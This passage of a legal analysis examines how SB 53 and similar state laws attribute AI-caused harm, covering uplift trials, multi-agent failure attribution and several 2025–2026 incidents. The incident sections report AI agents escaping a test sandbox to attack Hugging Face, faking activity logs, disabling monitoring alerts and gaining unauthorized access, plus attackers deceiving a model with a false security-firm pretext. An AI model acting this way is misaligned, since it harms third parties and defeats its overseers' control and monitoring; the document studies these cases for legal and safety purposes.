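That formula assumes that a model never makes anyone fail, and the trial gives some reason to doubt it. In one of the core tasks, the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Suppose 5 people in 100 succeed with a model and 5 in 100 succeed without one. Perhaps the model made no difference to anybody, or perhaps all five people who succeeded with it would have failed alone, and it misled five others who would have succeeded alone. Each participant belongs to only one group, so the trial can't tell these cases apart.

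An attacker also differs from the typical participant. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, who worked four hours a day and could not ask anyone for help. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. A record of the attacker's own conversations would be much better evidence about a particular attack. If it showed that he had been stuck for two months until a model identified his mistake, and that he moved on the next day, a court would hardly need an experiment to find that the model contributed.

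As in the blackout example, the average is more useful for the duty to assess, which concerns a risk across everyone who might use the model.

### Why the internet is the right comparison, more or less

A control group with internet access but no AI tools is close to the baseline in SB 53's public-information exclusion. Comparing the model's users with people who have no resources would attribute to the model information that they could have found in a public library. Comparing them with people who have a rival's chatbot would count the chatbot as a public source, which the act does not allow.

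The match is imperfect. A web page on which someone has posted a chatbot's answer is still available to the control group. More importantly, the exclusion covers information, while a trial measures what people manage to do. A patient explanation of textbook facts could help a novice a good deal, and a trial would then record uplift. The developer could still argue that the act lets it ignore every fact the model supplied.

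*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) also compared novices who had models with novices who had only the internet, but on biology problems solved at a computer. The novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Four of the problem sets also had results from experts using the internet, and the novices with models did better than those experts on three of them. The study was small, with 57 participants, but the whole interval is well above 1, which would mean the two groups of novices were equally accurate.

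The two trials bear on different parts of SB 53's definition, expert-level assistance and material contribution. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the models of 2025 could already give novices expert-level answers, but Hong and colleagues' results suggest that such answers had not yet made novices much better at laboratory work. A developer that tests only a model's answers will therefore tend to overestimate its contribution, though perhaps by less as models get better at guiding practical work.

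### One model at a time

In both trials, participants could switch between several companies' models, so the uplift can be attributed only to the models jointly, not to any one developer. Developers' own trials test a single model, but the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) found that only one of seven developers, Anthropic, had reported a human uplift trial. In it, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either basic internet resources alone or those resources plus Claude with its safeguards removed. Zhang and colleagues objected that trials of one model overlook people who combine several, and who might use one to get around another's safeguards.

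The companies' written thresholds follow the same pattern. They appear in system cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's abilities and risks. System cards matter legally because a developer can include the transparency report that SB 53 requires in them, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, covers models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and use such weapons, according to *CB Threat Models*, a third party's notes on the company's policy. Anthropic reworded the higher threshold, CB-2, which concerns novel weapons, to cover models that could functionally substitute for world-leading specialists, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*.

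"Significantly help" is close to the ordinary meaning of "materially contribute", since a model can significantly help someone who would have succeeded anyway. "Substitute for" is a stricter standard. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. According to a copy of an earlier card, *Claude Fable 5*, the company called the same judgment "much less clear" for Mythos 5 and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. A model can therefore fall short of a company's higher threshold and still contribute materially in the statutory sense.

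None of this wording mentions other models. The closest is in the 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, where Anthropic considered the uplift to people "who otherwise lack the ability" to develop such weapons. That phrase doesn't specify whether people who could develop them with help from a rival's chatbot count as lacking the ability. OpenAI's highest cybersecurity threshold, as eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* describes it, covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, given "the appropriate tools and access". This threshold allows for tools but still concerns what one model can do.

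To see what a test of one model misses, suppose researchers ran four groups: internet only, internet with model A, internet with model B, and internet with both. The table gives invented success rates for two pairs of models.

| | Internet only | With A | With B | With both | A's gain alone | A's gain for people who have B | A's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable models | 10% | 30% | 30% | 32% | 20 points | 2 points | 11 points |
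| Complementary models | 10% | 12% | 12% | 40% | 2 points | 28 points | 15 points |

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, averages what a participant adds across all the groupings it could join. Here, A's value is the average of its two gains, and A's and B's values add up to the whole increase. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) applies the Shapley value to credit among AI agents.

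A developer that tests only its own model measures the gain from using that model alone. For interchangeable models, this figure fits SB 53 best, because it stops each company from blaming the other. For complementary models it is badly misleading, since both companies could honestly report a gain of 2 points while the two models together quadrupled the success rate. The Shapley value avoids both errors, but no statute uses it, and estimating it requires many participants. Four models would need 16 groups, or 1,216 people if each group were the size of Hong and colleagues' control group.

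### Which agent made the mistake

Zhang, Yin and colleagues started the work on failure attribution with *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 systems in which several AI agents worked together on questions that require research, such as web searches. Three experts spent about 84 hours reading the logs and marking the agent and step responsible for each failure, and these labels serve as the benchmark's known answers.

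The benchmark uses a but-for test, under which a mistake is decisive if correcting it, with the earlier steps unchanged, would have turned failure into success. If several mistakes qualify, only the earliest counts. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) is among the later work that keeps this rule. Tort law has no such rule, so although the benchmark does not attribute the failure to an agent that made a later decisive mistake, the agent's developer could not rely on that in court.

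The researchers then asked language models to find the same answers from the logs. The best method for naming the agent was right 53.5 percent of the time, and the best for naming the step was right 14.2 percent. The methods did better across many failures, where they correctly identified the agent that failed most often, but an investigator of a disaster has only one case.

Newer models have narrowed the gap. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic on Who&When. They named the right agent in 57 to 82 percent of cases. They named the right step in 43 to 52 percent of the shorter logs, which average 9 steps, and in 25 to 39 percent of the longer ones, which average 29. The benchmark had been public for over a year, so the models might have seen some of the answers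 in training.

Even correctly identifying the agent responsible for a failure might not identify a developer. In the systems that Zhang, Yin and colleagues generated automatically, every agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The benchmark's labels give an agent's role, such as browsing the web, whereas the state laws concern a company's model. An investigator can connect the two only if a record shows which model each agent was running.

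### Why the log often does not decide it

Part of the difficulty is that Who&When's logs contain what the agents produced but not everything they received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, judged that at least 21 percent of Who&When's cases can't be reliably decided from such logs. They built a benchmark of 220 failures with full records, including each agent's instructions, the messages it received and the results of its tools. A language model with the full records identified the right agent in about 66 percent of cases and the right step in 30 percent. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, the figures fell to 54 and 17 percent.

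Much of the remaining difficulty is in defining responsibility. Suppose that one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent lets it through. Under the Who&When rule, the first agent is responsible, because correcting its mistake would have prevented the failure. Under the rule that Chen and colleagues use, the fact-checking agent is responsible, because the system could still have recovered until the check failed. The two groups disagree about whether a later failure to intervene displaces an earlier mistake, which is much the same dispute that courts have about superseding causes.

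*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which three experts separately read the same 289 logs and marked every step that helped to cause the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, 16.2 percent were marked by all three and 56.1 percent by only one. The experts often disagreed because they had different ideas of what the agents should have done, such as whether to search the web first or write a program. The paper concludes that it is often wrong to assume that a failure has a single root cause. Companies on opposite sides of a lawsuit could easily find experts who sincerely disagreed.

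An investigator can settle some of these disputes by replaying a run with one step changed and seeing whether the outcome changes. But agents behave differently from run to run, so a replay may succeed by chance. *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) cites evidence that many apparent repairs succeed this way, and describes one method that accepts a repair if it works in two of three replays. If a system would succeed 40 percent of the time without any repair, a useless repair would pass that test about 35 percent of the time. The investigator therefore also has to replay the unrepaired run and compare the success rates. Even then, as *ReplayRCA* (2026) acknowledges, a step whose repair works need not be the earliest cause.

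Changing one step at a time also fails for overdetermined harm. *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (Li, Song et al., 2026) tests this with four agents doing arithmetic: a planner, two solvers, and one that combines the solvers' results. In some cases, both solvers' messages contained planted errors, and either error alone would have spoiled the answer. A method that corrected single messages missed every such case, because the other message was still wrong. A language model that only read the log also missed them all. The paper's own method, which also corrects pairs of messages, got all of them right.

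The researchers knew the correct messages because they had planted the errors, but an investigator would not know them. The method also depended on a complete record. In a larger simulated set, hiding a tenth of the links between messages cut the share of cases it solved exactly from 100 to 55 percent. No one can replay a disaster in full, either. An investigator might rerun the software against a simulated hospital, but would have to assume how staff reacted and how patients were injured.

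### Records an investigator would need

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends activity logs for every component of an agent, including each model if there are several. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) adds the context and memory that the agent was using, either in full or by version number, because manipulated material may have disappeared by the time anyone looks. Put together with the experiments above, the list is roughly this:

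| Record | What it helps to establish | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Name and version of each model | Whether a frontier model took part, and whose | The company running the agent |
| Instructions and messages each model received, and its answers | What help the model gave, and to whom | Whoever hosts the model |
| The model's reasoning before it acted | Why it chose the action | Whoever hosts the model |
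| Commands sent to tools, and their results | What the system actually did | The company running the agent, or the tool's supplier |
| Who assigned each task to which agent | Whether a person or another agent started the chain | The company running the first agent |
| Contents of the agent's memory at the time | Whether someone had planted false information | The company running the agent |

The record of who assigned each task is the easiest to lose. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that delegates a task to another, which then calls an outside service and obtains sensitive data. The log shows the second agent's call but not that the first agent started the task. If the two agents belong to different companies, the missing link may be in a log that the investigator doesn't know exists. *AUDITA* (2026) adds that companies keep logs for debugging, so the logs don't prove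 who wrote each entry or in what order the entries were written. A company under suspicion could have edited the records it relies on.

None of the three enacted state laws appears to require anyone to keep these records, and none includes SB 1047's duty to make a model's actions traceable. SB 53 requires a developer that redacts a published document to keep the unredacted information for five years, but those documents describe the company's plans and tests, not what a model did on a particular day. A large developer must also follow its own framework, so if it chooses to promise there that it will log its models' activity, it can owe a penalty for not doing so.

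The laws also put their duties on developers, but the companies that build and run agents hold many of the records in the table. A hospital's software supplier that connects three companies' models has no duty under these laws to record which model issued a command. If one of the models has published weights and runs on the supplier's own computers, its developer will have to rely on whatever the supplier chooses to share when deciding whether to report the event.

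## Incidents of 2025 and 2026 read against the definitions

Between November 2025 and September 2026, AI companies disclosed incidents in which their models got into computer systems without permission. Four cases show how SB 53's definitions apply in practice: an espionage campaign by a group that Anthropic labels GTG-1002, an intrusion into the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, a set of breaches during companies' tests, and access to an Australian Medicare portal. None is known to have killed or injured anyone, or to have cost anything near $1 billion, so none was a catastrophe under the act. But a small attack can show a developer what to assess, and some critical safety incidents are reportable well below that scale, including a model's deception of its developer, which requires no injury.

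On the facts now public, the cases come out roughly as follows:

| Case | Was the model's conduct on SB 53's list? | Known death or injury | Could the deception event apply? | Does the exception for evaluations matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Probably not, because people intervened | None | No | No, the attacks were real use |
| Hugging Face | Yes | None | Yes, arguably | Probably not, because the test was of hacking |
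| Breaches during tests | Yes, as unsupervised cyberattacks | None | Only if a model hid its conduct from its developer | Only if the test was meant to elicit deception |
| Medicare portal | Only if an agent acted unsupervised or evaded control | None | Only if a model hid its conduct from its developer | Only if the test was meant to elicit deception |

### GTG-1002 and the people who stayed involved

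Anthropic reported in November 2025 that it had detected a series of cyberattacks two months earlier. It attributed them with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had used the company's coding tool, Claude Code, against about thirty organizations and had got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, using other software that the operators had connected to it, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points in each hacking campaign.

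Anthropic did not have to report the espionage to California because SB 53's duties began only on January 1, 2026 (CalMatters, 2025). Even if the act had been in force, the case would have failed at the first step, which is showing enough harm. Nobody has reported an injury, and the losses are hard to value because copying a file leaves the owner with the original.

The harder question is whether a larger attack of the same kind would be a catastrophic risk. A cyberattack counts only if the model conducts it with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The law firm Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) shortens this to "no meaningful human oversight", which makes the test look easier to meet than it is, because the act requires that all three be absent. The operators may have watched little of the model's work, but they intervened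 at important points to decide whether the attack would go on to its next stage, and such decisions are hard to call meaningless. The 80 to 90 percent figure does not help much, because it measures how much work the model did, not how important the remaining decisions were.

The best-known case of criminals using a frontier model to attack companies probably falls outside the definition. Anthropic would have to assess the risk of a similar attack carried out with no involvement from the operators, but would not have to assess the risk of an attack like the one that happened.

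If the conduct had counted, Anthropic would have had a weak argument that its model did not contribute materially, because a model that does most of the work contributes materially in the ordinary sense of the words. For the same reason, the exclusion for combinations with other software would not have applied. Anthropic would have had a better argument under a but-for test. A state-backed group could presumably have hired more people and done the work by hand, so the model could have done much of the labor with little effect on whether the attack succeeded.

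Deception makes an event reportable only when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and the deception in this campaign was of other kinds. The operators deceived the model by posing as employees of a security firm doing defensive tests. The model also misled the operators at times, claiming to have obtained login details that did not work or secrets that were already public. It did not evade its users' control, since it was doing what they wanted.

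### Seven hundred agents at Hugging Face

The Hugging Face case is a much better fit, because no person directed the attack. OpenAI announced on July 21, 2026, that its models were responsible. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes the company's account that several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, were taking an internal test of hacking ability. For the test, OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse such work. They got out of the isolated environment, reached the internet and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers.

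In August OpenAI published a technical report, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation with Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents had found an unauthorized message board inside OpenAI's systems, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR (August 2026) reported more than 70,000 messages and files on the board in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that the agents also faked parts of their activity logs.

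Every agent ran on one developer's models, so we can tell whose activity to examine without working out which of the 700 agents made the decisive move. Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, lists OpenAI's own decisions to build a system with these abilities, set the test's conditions and objectives, and leave off the safeguards. These decisions are "development" and "use" under SB 53, and they contributed materially to whatever the agents did. The public-information exclusion does not help the company, because its agents did the hacking themselves.

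The conduct fits two of the act's three categories, since the agents carried out a cyberattack without human supervision and evaded their developer's control. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to talk of "rogue" models and lost control, arguing that it confuses autonomy with a badly specified reward on a task that people had assigned. This is a fair point about how to explain the attack, but it doesn't change the classification. OpenAI had confined the agents to a test environment, and an agent that leaves that environment has evaded control, whatever the cause. METR found that the agents seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test's scorer worked, but that doesn't change the classification either, because the definition doesn't require a motive.

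OpenAI therefore can't reasonably leave attacks of this kind out of the assessments of internal use that it summarizes for the state. Whether it had to report the attack as a critical safety incident is a separate question.

Nobody was hurt, so the events covering misused weights and loss of control don't apply. For the same reason, they don't apply to an episode in which, according to California's later complaint against OpenAI, agents obtained administrator-level access to critical systems inside the company.

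A catastrophic risk had not materialized either, on the strict reading of that event. The attack would qualify on the looser reading, but the officials who administer the law have evidently not adopted it.

### Whether the agents deceived their developer

That leaves the deception event, which needs no injury. Its first two elements look satisfied, because an agent that falsifies its own log uses a deceptive technique, and its developer relies on the log to monitor it. Even if the agents were trying to do well on the test and not to defeat monitoring, they still deceived the developer, just as an employee who falsifies the accounts to win a bonus deceives the auditor.

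The act also excuses deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". This exception applies only to the deception event, so Mission Local's description of the reporting rules as covering incidents "that happen outside of an evaluation" is too broad. The attack began in an evaluation, but "this behavior" most naturally means deceiving the developer, and OpenAI's test was meant to elicit hacking. The exception would have applied if OpenAI had been testing whether agents would tamper with their logs when they had the chance. That makes sense, since nobody needs a report each time researchers provoke the behavior they set out to study.

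OpenAI would have its best argument on the last element, that the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The company could argue that the models were able to do on July 10 everything they did a few days later, so the attack revealed a risk but did not increase it. It could add that hacking another firm for a test score is a long way from killing 50 people. The natural reply is that the word "demonstrates" means the event counts as evidence, so the comparison is with the risk as people understood it before. Hundreds of agents working together outside their developer's control, and hiding some of what they did, should raise almost anyone's estimate of that risk.

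But on that reading, which compares the incident with what the developer itself believed, a company that already knew its models were dangerous would have less to report than one that was surprised. California now alleges that OpenAI had such knowledge. A court could avoid the problem by comparing the incident with what the company had told the state or the public, since reports are meant to inform them. In SB 53's findings, the California Legislature called timely reports essential so that authorities learn of "ongoing and emerging risks". On balance the better reading is that the deception event applied, though a company that read the clause the other way would have had a respectable defense.

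State officials reached the opposite conclusion. Jonathan Snow, deputy director for homeland security at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Snow spoke 16 days before METR published its account of the message board, so he may not have known about the falsified logs unless OpenAI had told his office privately. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true but doesn't address the deception event, and neither statement binds a court.

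Wiener told the same outlet that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He is very probably right about the bill's reporting duty, which required neither injury nor deception and covered incidents in which a model acted on its own without a user's request. But the attack itself would not have been a critical harm under SB 1047, because nothing suggests that the damage came near $500 million.

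### Breaches during tests, and the partner who set them up

After OpenAI's disclosure, other companies looked at their own records, and from July to September 2026 Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that models had got into outside companies' systems during tests. Anthropic's disclosure involved three organizations. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reported that the evaluations were misconfigured, that the breaches dated back to April, and that a harmful software package from the company's Mythos 5 model had run on 15 systems. Mission Local adds that Reuters had tied OpenAI to a hijacking of a German website by its agents in May, which the company had not disclosed. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover any of these incidents.

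Some of the disclosures attributed the incident to a testing partner's mistake in setting up the test. If a partner means to seal off a practice network but leaves it connected to the internet, and a model told to break into a practice target breaks into a real company, the partner's mistake and the model's attack are both but-for causes of the breach. In a negligence suit, a jury could divide the fault between the partner and the developer. SB 53 has no procedure for dividing it. If the developer's activity contributed materially, the risk belongs in the developer's assessment however careless the partner was. The act also has no equivalent of New York's old clause on intervening people for the developer to invoke.

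The partner's mistake bears on whether the model evaded control. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* says that Claude models "broke out of their testing environments", which would mean they evaded control. If a misconfiguration had instead left the testing environment open, a model could have entered a real company's systems without getting past any control, and it would be hard to call that evasion. The attack would still count as a cyberattack if nobody was supervising. The distinction would matter for conduct that is neither a cyberattack nor one of the listed crimes, where evasion is the only category left.

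Outside testing isn't deployment under SB 53, but it is still part of a model's development, so the obstacle to reporting is again the lack of an injury. The deception event could apply only if a model had hidden what it was doing from its developer, and a model that enters the wrong network by mistake and leaves a complete record has deceived nobody. If the test was meant to find out whether the model would evade monitoring, the text leaves unclear whether deception that begins inside the test and continues in a stranger's network is still "in the context" of the evaluation. The sensible answer is that the exception ends where the test was supposed to end, because the developer designed the test to elicit deception, not an attack on a third party.

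Divided responsibility also affects who learns of an incident. The 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, but a partner that runs the test on its own computers may hold the only logs. The partner has no duty to report unless it is also a frontier developer. Both the partner and the company whose systems the model entered could still report voluntarily, because the Office of Emergency Services must accept reports from the public as well as from developers.

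### The Medicare portal

The June 2026 access to an Australian Medicare portal differs from the other cases because patients' information held by a government was at stake. California's complaint against OpenAI lists attacks by the company's agents on "foreign government databases storing sensitive health information", but that passage does not name the countries, so it is unclear whether the Australian portal is one of them.

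The definition covers deaths, injuries and losses outside California. Whether the conduct counts depends first on who was in charge. If a person used a model to get into the portal and directed it as the GTG-1002 operators did, the conduct would fall outside the list. If an agent got in with nobody supervising it, or after escaping its developer's control, the conduct would count, and the developer's part would be as clear as OpenAI's was in the attack on Hugging Face.

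The threshold would still exclude the event itself. Exposing medical records can seriously harm patients, but it isn't a bodily injury and would be hard to call property damage. If an agent had altered a single record and a patient had received the wrong drug as a result, the developer would have had to report a loss of control that caused an injury. The developer would have no such duty if the agent read a million records without changing any. The difference makes sense in a law about physical catastrophe, though most people would probably expect the authorities to hear about the second event too.

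The only other definition the incident could meet is the deception event. If the agent gained access to the database during a test of its ability to use websites, for example, the exception for evaluations would not protect the developer. But the state would still need evidence that the agent had concealed its activity from the developer, because accessing a government's database without permission deceives, at most, the government.

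### What the state learned, and how

No report to a California agency about any of the four cases appears to be public. That does not prove that nobody filed one, because such reports are exempt from public-records requests. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), the Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymized, aggregated information about incidents each year from 2027, so a reported case might appear only as part of a total.

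Snow's statement suggests that the state did not expect a report on Hugging Face. At the same hearing, Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She also said none of the companies had met the law's reporting thresholds when the law passed. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) likewise described the bar for reportable incidents as high. Lawmakers set it high at least partly on purpose. In its September 2025 analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill's authors had narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm.

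Since then, the state's information has come from other sources. Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a similar demand by 15 states. OpenAI then admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of these incidents if nobody was hurt and no agent deceived its developer in the way the statute covers.

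Bonta filed that complaint on November 16. Its caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than SB 53, so the case avoids nearly every question in this section. The complaint calls the event "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" and alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight and misled the public about its safeguards. The state doesn't have to show that anyone died or that a risk was catastrophic. It will still have to prove causation, since California courts apply the substantial-factor test to public nuisance, but connecting the company's conduct to the danger takes far fewer steps than connecting a model to a disaster. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. If those include the framework it published under SB 53, the same facts would also violate that act.

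The complaint's title does not list damages among the remedies, so a win for the state would not by itself compensate Hugging Face. An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". The breaches at Anthropic and Meta support the spokesperson's factual point, but other companies' failures are not much of a defense to a claim about OpenAI's own.

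One allegation may matter more for SB 53 than the attack itself. In its account of the suit, the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) says that OpenAI reported in early October that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Agents at work inside a company are not being evaluated, so the evaluation exception would not apply. A model that openly switches off a monitor has not necessarily deceived anyone, but suppressing an alert so that no one sees it comes close to the act's wording. If the agents did this in ordinary work, it is a stronger case for the deception event than the Hugging Face attack was. It is not public whether OpenAI filed a report.

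### Rewriting the list of reportable events

On September 18, Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) directed state agencies to recommend changes to the law. It asked for a new definition of critical safety incident that includes "a range of loss-of-control incidents", such as those large developers had recently reported. Newsom thus came close to admitting that the current definition does not cover them, although a governor's order can't settle what a statute means. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, also asked for amendments. It proposed that developers monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face incident without requiring an injury, and perhaps the Medicare portal incident if the access happened during a test. It would not cover GTG-1002, because the group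 was using a released product. The duty to monitor would also not by itself require developers to report incidents to the state.

On November 10, Ziosi and colleagues wrote in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, that California would need to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. Eight days later, Governor Newsom released recommendations he had ordered, which would expand incident reporting and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). They would also cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

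Widening the definition would matter more than shortening the reporting deadline. OpenAI announced its models' part in the attack on July 21, so the state would have learned little from an earlier report that was not in the company's own statement. The account of the falsified logs came five weeks later, and a report due in two days would not have included it unless the law also required a follow-up. But OpenAI acknowledged to the outside investigators that it had detected irregular activity as early as May. If the law had required companies to report losing control of an agent even when no one was injured, and if that activity amounted to a loss of control, the state could have heard about it some two months before the agents reached Hugging Face.

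Legislators could introduce bills from December 7, and any that pass in the coming year will go to Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra. The governor's office listed recommendations on standards, audits, shutdowns and reports, but none of them would change the words "materially contribute".

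## Harm produced by several models, tools or agents: worked cases

One company's models carried out the entire attack on Hugging Face, so nobody had to divide responsibility among developers. Assigning responsibility will be harder when agents running on different companies' models work together. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that developers build and test AI systems in isolation although the systems will soon interact. They also warn that a group of agents may develop dangerous capabilities that nobody can ascribe to any single member.

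The six cases below are invented. Each ends in a single loss of $1.2 billion, with no deaths or injuries, which exceeds the dollar thresholds in SB 1047, New York's 2025 RAISE Act and SB 53. New York and Illinois have since copied SB 53's definition, so the cases use it as the current law of all three states. Alder and Birch are fictional companies whose models are large enough to give them a developer's full duties under every text. The comparison assumes that SB 1047 and the 2025 RAISE Act are in force.

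### Two halves of a weapon

A man wants to close a container port. Alder's model tells him how to make a long-lasting toxic chemical, and Birch's model works out how to spread it over the terminal. He couldn't use either answer without the other. The port's customers have to destroy $1.2 billion of cargo and equipment.

SB 1047's weapons category covers only mass casualties, so the Attorney General would have had to argue that the loss was a comparably grave harm. That argument would probably have succeeded, since the loss is more than twice the figure the bill set for cyberattacks. Both models materially enabled the loss on any reading, because the man needed both halves. The combination exclusion would not have helped either company, even if using two chatbots in turn counts as combining them. Birch's plan was useless without Alder's chemical, so each model added to what the other could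 bring about.

The 2025 New York text counts property damage from a chemical weapon, but because a man inflicted this harm, the state would have had to meet the three conditions on intervening human actors against each company, and the results could differ. One condition, as AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces it, requires only that better design or security could have prevented the man's conduct, and doesn't specify whose. If Alder had every reasonable filter and Birch had none, the condition would still hold against Alder on a literal reading, because a filter at Birch would have stopped the man. The more natural conclusion is that the loss was Birch's critical harm and not Alder's.

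When two frontier models each provide half of the help with a chemical weapon, the outcome under SB 53 depends on the words "a frontier model" and "expert-level assistance". If either half was expert-level assistance, the incident qualifies, and the release of each model contributed to the loss. If a good undergraduate could have managed either half, and only combining them took expertise, then no single model gave expert-level assistance, and on a literal reading the loss does not count. A judge could avoid that result by reading "a frontier model" to include two models, because words in the singular include the plural under California and New York law, and Illinois law allows the same reading.

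Before any harm occurs, each company has to assess the risk from its own model's part in it. Alder can foresee that a user who has made a toxic chemical will look elsewhere for advice on spreading it, so it can't dismiss the risk merely because its model refuses to give that advice. Afterwards both companies have to report, but the time limit starts only when a company knows enough, and Birch might not connect a conversation about wind with a poisoned port until the police contact it.

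### Two models that would each have been enough

A gang starts two agents, one on Alder's model and one on Birch's, tells each to wreck a power company's equipment, and leaves them to act on their own. Each agent gets in by its own route. In the same second, each sends a command that would be enough by itself to burn out the company's largest transformers. The transformers burn out, and replacing them costs $1.2 billion.

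This harm is overdetermined, like the destruction of a house by two fires when either would have been enough. A California jury could find that both models caused it, although neither passes the but-for test. "Materially contribute" is at least as easy to satisfy as California's substantial-factor test, so under SB 53 the loss is probably attributable to both companies. That is less certain in Illinois, where courts define a substantial factor more strictly, so the same statutory wording could lead to different results in the two states.

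The phrase "materially enabled" creates the same problem in the earlier texts. Apart from that problem, SB 1047 would easily have covered the attack, because a model conducted a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. In New York, the state would first have had to show that the gang's instruction was not "meaningful human intervention".

Small changes to the facts matter. *AUDITA* criticizes research on AI agent failures for looking for a single culprit, when an outcome may also be pre-empted or result from an omission. If Birch's command arrived ten seconds late, nothing was left to destroy, and Birch's model contributed nothing to the loss. Birch still has to assess this risk beforehand, because it can't know whose agent will be faster.

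Birch's duty to report its late command is less clear. SB 1047 and the 2025 New York text would very probably have required a report, since a failed attack can be evidence that the risk has increased. SB 53 requires a developer to report any critical safety incident "pertaining to" its frontier models. The destruction of the transformers is a critical safety incident because of what Alder's agent did, and it surely pertains to Birch's model, which was attacking the same equipment. "Pertaining to" is looser than "materially contribute", so Birch should report the command. If both commands had failed, neither company would have had to report under SB 53.

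The statutory text is harder to apply to an omission. The power company might have used a third developer's model to watch for intruders, and that model might have missed both agents. The incident already involves a frontier model conducting a cyberattack, so the question is whether releasing the monitoring model materially contributed to the loss. It probably did if the power company had dismissed its human night staff because it had the model, but probably not if it would otherwise have had no monitoring.

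### Twenty agents in a chain

A criminal divides a theft into twenty steps and gives each to a separate agent. One collects the names of a bank's staff, another translates a form, another checks a reference number, and the last submits a payment order. The agents run on five companies' frontier models, four agents per company, and none receives the whole plan. The criminal starts the agents at midnight and leaves them to run unsupervised. By morning they have moved $1.2 billion out of the bank.

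Each agent did about a twentieth of the work, but the definitions concern the developer's activity with its model, not individual agents. One company deployed the four agents on Alder's model, so Alder's share is nearer a fifth. Either share is well above the 1.2 percent of fault for which Owens-Illinois had to pay in *Rutherford*, although that decision set special rules for asbestos. Since the theft needed all twenty steps, every company's model also passes the but-for test, which neither model passes in the transformer case. A company whose agents only translated forms would have to argue that its part was necessary but minor, and that argument could succeed.

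SB 53's wording is harder to apply to the theft itself. It requires that a frontier model do something that would be theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". A clerk who translates a form without knowing that it is part of a fraud is not a thief. If each agent took only one innocent-looking step, a human in any of those positions might also have been innocent, and only the steps taken together amounted to theft. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that an investigator will seldom find a single culprit and will more often have to work out where an intent arises across several collaborating parts.

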